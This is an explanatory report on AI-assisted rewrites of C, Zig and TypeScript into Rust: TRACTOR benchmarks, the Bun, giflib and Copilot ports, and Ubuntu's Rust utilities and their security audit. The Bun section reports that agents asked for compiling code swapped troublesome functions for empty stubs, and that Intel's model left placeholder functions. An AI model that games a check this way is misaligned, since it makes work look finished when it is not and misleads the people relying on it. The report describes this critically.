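Okhravi and colleagues count a translation as correct if it behaves like the C program in every test, but they say this does not prove the two programs are equivalent. Wallach raises the more basic problem that old projects often have weak test suites and no written specification, so the only record of what the program should do is the code, which contains mistakes.

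Users may depend on some of those mistakes. ACTOR's prompts therefore instruct the agent to reproduce bugs exactly, but it doesn't always comply. Schesch and Ernst list 30 causes of failed cases, and in nine of them the Rust program arguably handled input better. For example, some C programs silently cut off long input, while the Rust versions processed all of it. The tests counted this as an error. That is correct if another program relies on the shorter output but not if the cut-off was an accident, and the code doesn't show which is the case.

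Undefined behaviour is harder still. After an error such as writing past the end of an array, what a C program does can depend on the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Okhravi and colleagues use the program compiled with clang, a widely used C compiler, as the reference. If the compiled program reliably gives a certain output, the Rust version should give the same output, even if it results from a memory error.

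Taken literally, this would defeat the purpose of the rewrite. If clang's version of the earlier password check always let in a user who typed nine letters, an equivalent Rust program would have to do the same. For now, the laboratory excludes tests with known undefined behaviour from its automatic scores and assesses them separately. It considers a silent change in behaviour the most dangerous outcome, but says it is unclear how best to handle such cases. For security, stopping with an error is usually the sensible choice, though the maintainers should know everywhere the new program does this.

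### What tests, fuzzing and proofs can miss

Published success rates for C-to-Rust translators are usually the share of translations that pass the translator's own check. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, examined how reliable these checks are. Hassnain found 34 translators that use language models. For eleven of them, runnable versions of both the original C and the translated Rust had been released. Hassnain ran both versions on new inputs, ignoring any difference that arose from undefined behaviour.

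All eleven translators had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 gave wrong results or crashed on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, and for 81 of these the released check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that would have revealed the fault. Some of the translators date from 2024, so the number of defects is weak evidence of what current models can do, but a better model does not fix a check that leaves out the inputs that reveal faults.

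Unit tests run chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They take little effort and are easy to understand, but they miss whatever their author did not think of. In one translated library, a function meant to add the first few characters of a string to a buffer always added the whole string. The translator's 14 tests never called that function. Tests can also fail without anyone noticing. In a translated poker program, the test printed that it had failed but returned the exit code for success, and the automated check read only the exit code.

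Differential fuzzing tries far more inputs and doesn't need expected answers written in advance, because the C program supplies them. It can miss behaviour that its generator rarely or never triggers. The developers of a translated compression program reported that it passed a million random inputs, but all were at least ten characters long, so none was an empty file. Given an empty file, the C version writes a final block and the Rust version writes nothing. Fuzzing worked well where it compared the full results. Hassnain found six faulty files in one translator's release. The translator's fuzzer had rejected all six, but the researchers who released them had included them by mistake.

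An equivalence proof can cover every input, but only within the proof's limits and assumptions. VERT, a 2024 translator, used a model checker, which examines every possible case up to a set bound. VERT recorded one translation as verified even though it computed *n*² where the C computed *n*(2*n* − 1). A fault kept the checking code from reaching the line that compared the two results, and the same was true of all 90 of VERT's recorded passes of this kind.

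Repairing that fault would not have been enough, because the checker covered only *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, where the two formulas agree. A proof of equivalence would be valid for those inputs, but at *n* = 2 the C program returns 6 and the Rust program returns 4.

Proofs across two languages also need a precise definition of what programs in each language mean. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* argues that Rust has no complete formal semantics, only research models of simplified versions. CLEAR avoids this problem by comparing LLVM code, but its results then apply only to the programs as compiled, not to Rust source code in general.

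Checks also need to be tested, for example by planting bugs in a good translation and counting how many the check catches. Only one of the 34 translators had been tested on translations known to be wrong. Hassnain planted bugs for the re-test, and the share caught ranged from 20% to 91%, depending on the translator. The true number of defects is therefore probably well above 160.

TRACTOR's own tests also have gaps. Hassnain re-tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36, including 26 that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. In 14 of those 26, the Rust version differed from the C only in how it read numbers. For example, C accepts a space before a number where the Rust version reports an error. Even this small difference could stop a product from reading its old configuration files.

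### Translating whole repositories

Most of the programs in TRACTOR's batteries have fewer than 1,000 lines, while the libraries that matter most for security can have tens or hundreds of thousands. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 100 complete C repositories with hand-written Rust interfaces and tests. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, solved 15% of the tasks on its first attempt and 37% with feedback from the compiler and tests.

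A year later, ACTOR passed the tests for 56 of 87 repositories without seeing those tests, and for 82 when it could see them. Schesch and Ernst excluded 13 other repositories whose tests contained errors. Most of the improvement reflects problems with the benchmark. In 21 of the 26 additional repositories, the tests expected a result that the original C did not produce or that nobody could work out from it, such as output without a final line break. The other five contained translation errors. The repositories average about 930 lines.

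*SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports the best test results. Its Rust translations of all eight repositories compiled and passed the original end-to-end tests, which run the finished program as a user would. A rival tool, EvoC2Rust, could not produce a compiling version of any of them. *SpeC2Rust* calls this complete semantic equivalence, but Hassnain's results show how much such tests can miss.

libgit2 is a much harder test. Schesch and Ernst write that DARPA's evaluators tried all six teams' translators on it and found that only one produced anything "even close to correct". That was ACTOR, which also scored highest for style, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.6 for the next best. This comes from the winning team, but the evaluators chose the program, so ACTOR's developers could not have tuned their prompts to it as they did for the smaller cases.

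Intel's IDEAS translated libgit2 from about 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of Rust with no `unsafe` code. It translated the code in about 4,600 pieces at an average of 55 cents each, for a total of about $2,500. That is 2.3 cents a line, less than half of what the Great Refactor budgets for AI. The Rust version compiled, but `git blame`, the command that shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

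Arvinte and Cornelius had withheld the existing tests to see how hard the result would be to repair. In one fault, the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. The model had also left some file-handling functions as empty placeholders, which still compile. A developer working with a coding agent needed eight hours and $6.50 of AI use to get `git blame` to produce exactly the right output on a large repository and to get the official benchmark script to run without crashing.

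This is encouraging, but it covers only a small part of what libgit2 does. At eight hours per 112,000 lines, repairing the Great Refactor's 100 million lines would take about 7,100 hours, or less than four years of one person's work. The real figure would be many times higher, because someone would also have to check all the other functions.

AI can do some of that checking. Intel asked Claude Mythos Preview to write equivalence tests for 68 small C libraries. In the median library, its tests reached 91% of the branches (the paths a program can take at each decision) and cost $4.20. As feedback for IDEAS, they worked as well as tests written by experts. But a test can run a branch without trying the value that makes it fail, and none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines.

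### Whether TRACTOR is still needed

ACTOR raises the question of whether C needs a special translation programme. It consists of two prompts and an ordinary coding agent, yet on TRACTOR's own benchmark it beat SmartC2Rust, a specialised tool with 38,000 lines of Python. In Intel's results, too, choosing a better general model helped more than specialised testing. Switching from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained ten projects on the first attempt, while adding test feedback gained seven with GPT-5.4 and two with Sonnet 4.6. Companies have also begun to use AI for large production rewrites.

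In a 2026 keynote, Wallach asked, "LLMs are increasingly amazing; do we still need TRACTOR?" He answered that translating code is hard, but showing that the new code is equivalent is harder. The programme has to persuade teams to give up working C code. That takes evidence of equivalence, and many old projects lack the tests to provide it.

The evidence so far supports Wallach on this point, though it doesn't support paying for six separate translators. A general agent may soon translate most libraries well enough to compile and pass the available tests. Only hidden tests, a program chosen by outsiders and Hassnain's re-test showed where compiling and passing those tests was not enough. The most lasting parts of TRACTOR may be its public benchmark and tools such as CLEAR, which would be just as useful for checking Rust written by a general agent.

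Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, also thinks specialised research can still help. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) announces a three-year PhD project at Bristol, which Canonical funds with matching support from UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder. Wang leads the project and David co-supervises it. The student, Alex Wood, will work on translating repositories of hundreds of thousands of lines, combining language models with fuzzing and formal equivalence checks.

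The case studies are AppArmor, which restricts what programs on Ubuntu may do, and snap-confine, which helps isolate applications from the rest of the system. Both are critical to Ubuntu's security and contain the kind of low-level code that is hardest to translate safely. Canonical has not promised to use the results. The work was due to begin in late 2026, so it would finish around 2029. General agents may be able to translate both programs long before then. The project's work on how to tell a translation error from an ambiguity in the original C is the part most likely to stay useful.

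## Large rewrites that companies have done with AI

While DARPA's teams worked through benchmarks, companies began using AI to rewrite software they run every day. Three projects in 2026 moved code to Rust. Google replaced the C library giflib, Bun's developers ported about 535,000 lines from the Zig language, and GitHub ported the core of its Copilot coding assistant from TypeScript. C and Zig are memory-unsafe, so the first two rewrites could remove memory errors. TypeScript is already memory-safe, so GitHub's project is useful evidence about cost and method but not about security.

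### giflib: 3,000 lines of C

giflib is the kind of widely used C parser that the Great Refactor would pick. It is also tiny. 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, a report for the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, puts it at about 3,000 lines, less than 2% of curl.

Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave GIFLIB's C code to the company's Gemini model and asked it to rewrite the code in Rust. They kept the original symbols, the names by which other programs find a library's functions, so that existing software could use the new version without changes. The GIFLIB project warns contributors on its website against redesigning the library because countless applications would break.

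Gemini's first output needed correcting by hand. It had trouble determining which code owns the memory behind a pointer and how long that memory stays valid, especially where Rust and C call each other. C code doesn't specify either, and these gaps also cause problems for TRACTOR's translators. They appeared here even though the library was small.

The engineers then compared the two versions, with Gemini revising the Rust as they went. Both versions had to decode more than 30 million real GIFs to the same pixels. If those files were a random sample of the GIFs Google handles, 30 million matches would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one file in ten million decodes differently. But attackers don't send random samples, so Google also fuzzed the code for six days and 200 million runs.

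The fuzzing found two faults in the original C: the decompression code mishandled an unusual case, and an earlier patch had introduced a write past the end of a buffer. Outside researchers later reported the second fault, now CVE-2026-26740, but by then Google was running the Rust version and was not exposed. Fuzzing of giflib goes back at least to *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019), which described an integer overflow and a division by zero. A patch that adds a memory flaw to old, much-tested C supports rewriting, though it is only one case.

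The switch protected Google, but everyone still using the C library needed a fix. Google has published its version as giflib-rs, which other users can adopt.

The Rust version runs about as fast as the C version. Google also removed the operating-system sandbox that had isolated image decoding, which shortened the longest delays. But a sandbox limits the damage from any flaw, including a mistake in the `unsafe` code that a drop-in library needs to handle C's pointers. Giving up some protection for speed is probably reasonable for 3,000 lines tested this heavily, but it would be a poor practice for larger translations with weaker checks.

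### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. JavaScript frees memory automatically, and mixing the two approaches caused many crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists several use-after-free errors among the bugs fixed in the last Zig version, even though the team ran a memory-error detector on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock.

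Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the rewrite with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. The account is therefore partly an advertisement, but it is unusually detailed about what went wrong.

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the Zig code. He and Claude first spent three hours in a conversation that produced a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. AI agents then traced how long each piece of stored data had to stay valid, which Zig, like C, doesn't record. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for reasons the translation would fail, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were writing 1,300 lines a minute.

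None of this code worked at first. Some agents ran Git commands that disrupted the others' work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stubs, much as Intel's model had left placeholders in libgit2. Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions and ran them again instead of repairing files by hand. For example, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

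After the agents had cleared about 16,000 compiler errors, they turned to Bun's test suite. Its tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without translation. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May, 11 days after starting, Sumner merged the Rust version into Bun's main code. Every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and none had been skipped or deleted.

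The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. That is about six times the Great Refactor's AI budget per line. Intel's IDEAS cost far less per line on libgit2, but its output didn't have to pass any tests.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. They would have cost $600,000 at the $200,000 salary IFP assumes for a Rust engineer. Using AI saved less than three-quarters of that, before counting Sumner's own time, but took only about 1/33 of the time. The time probably mattered more, because Bun could not have stopped fixing bugs and adding features for a year. Sumner says the team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI.

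### What Bun's tests missed

Sumner compared a lot of the Rust with the Zig by eye and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences. But the change added more than a million lines, far too many for one person to read in 11 days, so Bun relied mainly on its tests and the AI reviewers.

Anthropic reports that 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) were found after the merge, or one known regression per 28,000 lines of Zig. The full test suite had detected none of them. The developers have fixed them all.

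Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them, simplified:

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line adds the file in every build, but Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added in that version, and a feature that updates web pages while a developer edits them sometimes broke. The debug version worked correctly.

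In another regression, Rust halted the program when it tried to write one place past the end of an array. The bug was an old one carried over from the Zig code. It surfaced because an agent had given a storage block a temporary limit of 64 entries, where the Zig code used up to 2,048, and nobody replaced that limit, so large projects ran out of room. Bun's Zig version for Linux and macOS would have written past the end, because the team had built it without bounds checks to make it faster. On Windows, Bun used a Zig build mode that keeps those checks. A compiler setting could therefore have provided part of the safety gain, although it would not have dealt with use-after-free.

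In July about 4% of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were inside `unsafe` blocks, roughly the same share as in Android. Most of these blocks are a single line that handles a C++ pointer or calls a C library. About a fifth of Bun is still C++, and Bun includes outside C and C++ libraries that the rewrite left alone, such as SQLite and the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser. Rust does not prevent flaws in that code.

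Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* criticizes automated translation for often producing Rust that still reads like the old language. Sumner wanted the Rust to resemble the Zig so that anyone who understood the original could also understand the translation, and the team plans to tidy it up gradually. That makes sense when the same people will maintain the code, but some of the safety comes later, as they remove more `unsafe` blocks.

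When Ladybird, a web browser project, moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, it used a stricter check, requiring the old and new versions to produce identical output, byte for byte. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a developer decided what to translate and in what order, and guided the work with hundreds of small prompts. The port took two weeks, came to about 25,000 lines and had no known regressions. Byte-for-byte comparison suits a parser because the same input should always give the same output, but much of Bun deals with networks, files and timing, where two correct runs can differ.

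After the merge, the team put Bun through 11 rounds of AI security review, and new fuzzers ran its parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. By July the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs still present in the last Zig release. One of them leaked about 3 MB each time a program used Bun to package a project. After packaging a project 2,000 times, the Zig version used 6.7 GB of memory and the Rust version used 0.6 GB. The Rust version was also 2–5% faster in most of Sumner's tests.

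Anthropic put the Rust version of Bun into its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, which other users could still get only as a preview.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

The Copilot runtime manages the assistant's sessions, its tools and its calls to AI models. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that GitHub rewrote it in more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, with coding agents writing most of the code, for roughly $120,000. That is 15 cents per line of Rust, compared with 21 cents for Bun, calculated the same way. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Toub estimates that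 a whole team would have needed a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

GitHub replaced the runtime piece by piece. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that the remaining TypeScript called the new Rust through N-API, an interface between JavaScript programs and compiled code. GitHub ran the existing end-to-end tests against each replacement and kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub also gave every agent session its own branch and copy of the files, which avoids the collisions that Bun's agents had. Rewriting the part that coordinates user sessions took 15 agent sessions.

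The changes arrived in 128 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), averaging about 6,250 lines of Rust each. Even at a fast 1,000 lines a day per person, reading them all would have taken 11 full-time reviewers the whole project. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub's colleagues also reviewed code and built the connections to other programs, although GitHub's publicity credited the port to one engineer and a team of agents.

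In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster than the old one when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times faster when it ran inside the program using it. In October, users still had to opt in to running it inside their program.

GitHub's gradual method lets users test new code while most of the old code is still in place, so a mistake is easier to trace, but someone has to review changes for months. Bun's method took 11 days, but its maintainers had to accept a million lines at once. A volunteer with a few free hours a week would struggle with either method.

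### One engineer, one month, one million lines

On 20 December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job on a team that would translate the company's largest C and C++ systems into Rust. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* reproduces the post. Hunt's personal goal was to remove every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030, and the team's guiding target was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code".

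Many readers took this for a plan to rewrite Windows. Four days later Hunt added that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust with AI. He said his team was researching how to move code between languages, and that Rust was not necessarily the final language. Slashdot's *Microsoft Says It's Not Planning To Use AI To Rewrite Windows* reports that the company also denied any such plan for Windows 11. The target is therefore what one research team hopes its tools will do, and Microsoft has not committed to a schedule.

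Bun passed the target, which had looked extravagant, within five months. Over 11 days, Sumner rewrote Zig code at a rate of about 1.5 million lines a month. The rate falls to about 360,000 if the period is extended to the Claude Code release, by which time other people had also worked on the code. The Copilot runtime grew by about 240,000 lines of Rust a month. For comparison, Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) says that Microsoft's own move of DirectWriteCore, a text-drawing library, from C++ to Rust covered 154,000 lines in about six months, or 26,000 a month.

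So one engineer can now produce translated code at Hunt's pace. These rewrites don't show whether anyone can do so with C++ on the scale of Microsoft's largest systems. Bun was translated from Zig and Copilot from TypeScript, and giflib, which is written in C, has only about 3,000 lines.

### Why neglected libraries would be harder

*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls Hunt's target dangerously naive as a guide for ordinary organisations, because most of the effort comes before the translation. It recommends untangling the old system so its parts can be replaced separately, learning what the system is supposed to do, making the code more uniform, building up the tests, and setting up the old and new versions to run side by side. Much of this was already in place for the 2026 rewrites. Bun had a huge test suite, GitHub had end-to-end tests, and Google had millions of real images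 and a format that has hardly changed in decades.

Few of the neglected libraries that IFP wants to start with will have tests like these. When it was unclear why the code behaved as it did, Sumner and Toub could settle the question themselves or ask a colleague, but the people who know this about a neglected library may have left.

The companies also controlled where the new code ran. Google could compare versions before changing its own servers, and Anthropic could send Claude Code users a corrected Bun as soon as a regression appeared, so 19 regressions were tolerable. The developers of a library inside a bedside monitor might not hear about the same faults for months, and corrections would take far longer to arrive. Google's project comes closest to what an independent organisation would do, because Google is an outside user of giflib, but Google still needed only its own permission to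 switch.

Companies can also lose access to the best model. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a time after the Bun rewrite. Sumner had already merged the code by then, but an organisation with hundreds of libraries in progress would need to be able to switch models.

curl shows what happens when outsiders do the rewriting. In the autumn of 2026 two AI-made versions in Rust appeared, and the developer of one put its cost at $8,600. If it covers all of curl's C, that is about five cents a line, which happens to be the Great Refactor's AI budget. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, is impressed by the speed but replies that writing code once was never the hard part. The agents had thousands of tests and excellent documentation to work from, and their models had trained on curl's code for years. curl itself came out of decades of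 decisions and complaints from users, and it keeps changing, so a Rust version would soon fall behind unless people kept working on it.

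## Ubuntu's switch to system utilities written in Rust

Ubuntu's switch to Rust utilities is a test of Stenberg's point that writing the code is the easy part, because the code already existed. Since October 2025, Canonical has been replacing the basic command-line tools in Ubuntu, its widely used version of Linux, with versions written in Rust. People wrote most of these replacements over many years, so the case is weak evidence about AI translation but much better evidence about getting new code adopted and maintained.

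The core utilities are more than a hundred small programs, such as `ls`, which lists files, and `rm`, which deletes them. People type these commands, but scripts run them far more often, to install updates, make backups and start services. Ubuntu has switched from the C versions written by GNU, a free-software project that began in the 1980s, to Rust reimplementations from uutils, an open-source project.

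Canonical also replaced `sudo`, which lets permitted users run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. The original is about as old as GNU, and *sudo-rs Headed to Ubuntu* (Aas, 2025) describes it as complex and highly configurable. The replacement, sudo-rs, comes from the non-profit Trifecta Tech Foundation.

### Three releases

A new version of Ubuntu comes out every April and October, numbered by year and month. In even years, the April version is a long-term support (LTS) release, which many companies run on their servers because it gets years of fixes and few other changes.

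In March 2025, Ubuntu planned to make the Rust tools the default in 25.10 and, if that went well, in 26.04 LTS. This would give users six months to find faults before the tools reached most servers. Version 25.10 switched to uutils on schedule and, as announced, made Ubuntu the first major Linux distribution to use sudo-rs by default.

Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, which copy, move and delete files. *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (unclestephen, 2026) reports that the Rust versions still had eight race conditions on 22 April, just before the release. Race conditions, which let another program interfere between two steps of an operation, are especially dangerous in these commands because scripts often run them as root in directories where other users can also write.

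The last step also went wrong at first. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* that the Rust `cp` entered the development version of 26.10 in July but was immediately removed because it broke the build process for live images (copies of Ubuntu that start from a USB stick). It returned on 17 August, 17 months after Canonical published the plan. Version 26.10 is the first with a full set of Rust core utilities. Canonical's next target is ntpd-rs, which keeps the computer's clock accurate and should become the default in 27.04.

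### Test scores, and the faults that got past them

uutils measures its compatibility by running GNU's own test suite on the Rust programs. In March 2025 they passed 507 tests, according to heise's *GNU Coreutils soon to be replaced*. The table continues the series with figures from heise, from heise's *Rust Coreutils 0.6 reaches 96 percent GNU compatibility*, uutils' *Releases*, Linuxiac's *Rust-Based uutils Coreutils 0.10 Reaches 93.5% GNU Compatibility* and OpenNET's *Выпуск uutils 0.13, варианта GNU Coreutils на языке Rust. Уязвимость в uutils* (2026).

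| uutils version | Tests passed | Tests in the suite | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 522 | 618 | 84.5% |
| 0.6 | 622 | 646 | 96.3% |
| 0.8, released with Ubuntu 26.04 | 630 | 665 | 94.7% |
| 0.9 | 625 | 690 | 90.6% |
| 0.10 | 645 | 690 | 93.5% |
| 0.13, November 2026 | 684 | 718 | 95.3% |

The share fell after version 0.6, probably because the suite kept growing. Linuxiac's *Rust Coreutils 0.13 Reaches 96% GNU Compatibility* (2026) gives 96.7% for the latest version by leaving out 11 tests that did not run. The comparison has also helped GNU, because uutils contributors working on 0.13 sent it 82 changes, mostly tests for unusual cases that its suite had missed.

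Despite the high score, some faults that the suite missed reached users. The best known, a fault in `date` in Ubuntu 25.10, broke automatic updates, as Phoronix's *Rust Coreutils 0.3 Released With Some Major Speed-Ups, Better GNU Compatibility* notes. The Rust `date` ignored an option for showing when a file last changed, and printed the current time instead. A script that used this option to check when it had last looked for updates therefore behaved as if it had just done so. Affected machines stopped fetching security patches automatically, including the repair for `date`.

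Other faults were just as ordinary. When root moved files from one disk to another, the Rust `mv` made root their owner, which could lock out their original owners. Even a differently worded error message broke an existing test, according to unclestephen.

Linuxiac reports that in uutils 0.13 `cut` became 23% faster, `date` 22% and `join` 20%, while one rarely used encoding ran about 35 times as fast. These gains are over earlier Rust versions, so they do not show whether uutils is faster than GNU.

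### What the auditors found

Canonical reviews the security of every package it installs by default. Its review of uutils raised serious concerns, so it hired Zellic, a security firm, to examine it further. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* describes two rounds of work. From December 2025 to January 2026, Zellic examined the most security-sensitive utilities and found 73 issues. In February and March it examined the rest, found 40 more and sent uutils 30 sets of proposed fixes. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Zellic's ratings for the first 73 issues: 7 critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low.

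That is about one issue per utility, in programs that were passing most of GNU's tests. Canonical published 44 of the issues as CVEs, and none of those was a memory error.

*uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) lists all 44 CVE descriptions. Twelve are for race conditions. Five are for bugs that arise because Rust's text strings must be valid Unicode, while Linux file names and files can contain almost any bytes. For example, `comm`, which compares two files, replaced every byte it could not interpret as text and so corrupted its output without warning.

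Of the 44 descriptions, 14 present the fault as a departure from GNU's behaviour. In GNU's version, `kill -1` means "send signal number 1", and the user must also specify which process should receive it. The uutils version treated the same command as an instruction to terminate every process the user could reach. Even those of the 14 that look minor, such as `tr` putting the space character in the wrong class, can matter because a script running as root may use the result to decide what to delete.

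The worst of the faults, according to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, was in `chroot`, which runs a program inside a chosen directory as if that directory were the whole disk. The Rust version entered the directory and then, still running as root, looked up the name of the user who should own the program. On Linux this lookup can load code from the chosen directory once `chroot` has entered it, so anyone who could write there could run code as root. The fix was to look up the name before entering the directory, as GNU's version does.

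### A race between two lines of Rust

The `install` command, which copies a program into place and sets its permissions, had a typical race condition. This is a simplified form of corrode's example:

```rust
fs::remove_file(target)?;               // delete the old file
let mut new = File::create(target)?;    // open a new one by name
io::copy(&mut source, &mut new)?;       // fill it
```

Suppose root runs `install` to replace a program called `report` in a directory where other users can write. The first line deletes the old `report`. Before the second line runs, an attacker's program creates a symbolic link called `report` that redirects any program opening it to `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps its users' scrambled passwords. `File::create` follows the link and empties `/etc/shadow`, and the third line fills it with the new program. The gap lasts a fraction of a second, but the attacker's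 program can watch for it and try again each time `install` runs.

The fix replaces `File::create` with a call that creates the file only if nothing else has that name. The operating system does the check and the creation as one step, so the attacker can't add a link between them. If the link is already there, `install` stops with an error.

Rust's compiler accepts the faulty version because its rules cover the program's own memory, which all three lines use correctly. But `target` is only a name, which the operating system looks up again on every call. The compiler cannot check that the name still leads to the same file, since another program may change the disk between calls. corrode adds that Rust makes this mistake easier than C does in some ways. The simplest functions in Rust's standard library take a name each time, while C programmers more often open a file or directory once and keep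 using that connection.

This matters for AI translation, even though uutils was written from scratch rather than translated from GNU's code. A tool that kept the C code's sequence of calls to the operating system would probably keep most of GNU's precautions too. A tool that aims for the Rust a skilled developer would write, as DARPA wants from TRACTOR, might replace those precautions with the convenient functions that caused these problems. Ordinary differential fuzzing would be unlikely to reveal the difference, because both versions of `install` give the same result unless somebody interferes at the right moment.

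sudo-rs had a race condition as well. On 31 August 2026 its developers disclosed one in `sudoedit`, which lets a permitted user edit a protected file. With certain settings, an attacker could get a file written into a different directory and possibly gain more power over the machine. The flaw scored 6.4 out of 10 for severity, and Canonical released a fix the next day.

A reader of Ubuntu's update pointed out that Zellic's audit report excluded the process that builds the programs from source code. In November 2026, OpenNET described four further vulnerabilities that uutils had fixed in version 0.12 without announcing them. One, rated 9.9 out of 10, was in a build script that copied translated messages into the source code before compiling it. A translator could have written a message containing the characters that end a piece of text in Rust, and the compiler would have treated whatever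 followed as program code. Reviewers tend to look less closely at translations than at code, so a malicious translation might have got through.

### Who repairs the replacements

uutils depends largely on contributors from outside Canonical. An entry in uutils' *Releases* for a 2024 version credits 31 developers, 14 of them newcomers, and asks readers for sponsorship. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund paid for part of that work. Ubuntu's update thanks Sylvestre Ledru and the uutils community for responding quickly to the audit.

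Canonical gives the Trifecta Tech Foundation €40,000 a year for sudo-rs and ntpd-rs, according to Rudra. That would pay for roughly a fifth of one Rust engineer at the salary in the Great Refactor's budget. The sponsorship is only part of what Canonical spends. It also paid Zellic and formed an internal team from its engineering and security staff.

Fixing a bug in uutils doesn't by itself get the fix to users. Under its *Security Policy*, uutils promises security updates only for the latest version and leaves older ones to the distributions. But once an LTS release is out, Ubuntu normally adds only selected fixes instead of new versions, since a new version can break things that worked. Canonical therefore has to choose between adapting each fix to the old code and giving LTS users a new version with many other changes.

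Ubuntu fixed at least one flaw by moving to a newer version of uutils. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35354* (2026) lists a race condition in the Rust `mv` as fixed in 26.04 by a package of uutils 0.10, although 26.04 was released with 0.8. Version 0.10 also changed the behaviour of `date`, `head`, `tail` and many other commands, which is the kind of change many users choose an LTS release to avoid.

On 1 May, nine days after Canonical published the CVEs, Funk tested an up-to-date copy of Ubuntu 26.04 and found three of the faults still present. One, in `nohup`, could leave a command's output in a file that every user of the machine could read. Funk works on GNU coreutils and acknowledges that this may lead to overestimating the danger, but the tests are short and anyone can repeat them.

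Canonical also has to keep the GNU tools working. They remain available as a package for anyone who wants to switch back, and in Ubuntu 26.04 they still provide `cp`, `mv` and `rm`. A flaw in `mv` may therefore need separate fixes in the Rust and C versions. Script authors who support both versions have to test their scripts with each.

Rust programs need another kind of upkeep because they tend to rely on many small outside libraries. The reader who asked about the limits of the audit counted 523 entries in uutils' list of components and 409 bundled libraries in Ubuntu's package. If someone finds a flaw in one of these libraries, Canonical has to work out which programs contain that library and rebuild them. Its engineers have started to embed a list of components in some compiled Rust programs to make known flaws easier to trace, but the first trial left out uutils because of its unusual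 build process.

### Licences, older processors and old code

Few other distributions have followed. OpenNET names AerynOS and Apertis, both much smaller than Ubuntu. Fedora offers uutils as an optional package (Red Hat Bugzilla, *rust-coreutils-0.7.0 is available*, 2024). Holwerda, a Fedora user, still described a switch there as a possibility in September (*Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*, 2026). Debian, on which Ubuntu is based, has kept up with GNU's releases and added version 9.10 in February 2026.

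Some of the opposition is about the licence. GNU's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code on the same terms. uutils uses the MIT licence, which lets a company keep its changes private. One critic's complaints in the discussion of *Carefully But Purposefully Oxidising Ubuntu* included the new licence, the early version number and missing features. The BSD family of operating systems has used permissive licences for such tools for decades, but its tools are not meant as exact replacements for GNU's, so they never gave companies such an easy way to avoid the GPL. The choice of licence has nothing to do with Rust, and a translation project could avoid this dispute by keeping the original licence. It may have to do so if the original is under the GPL, because a translation is normally a derived work.

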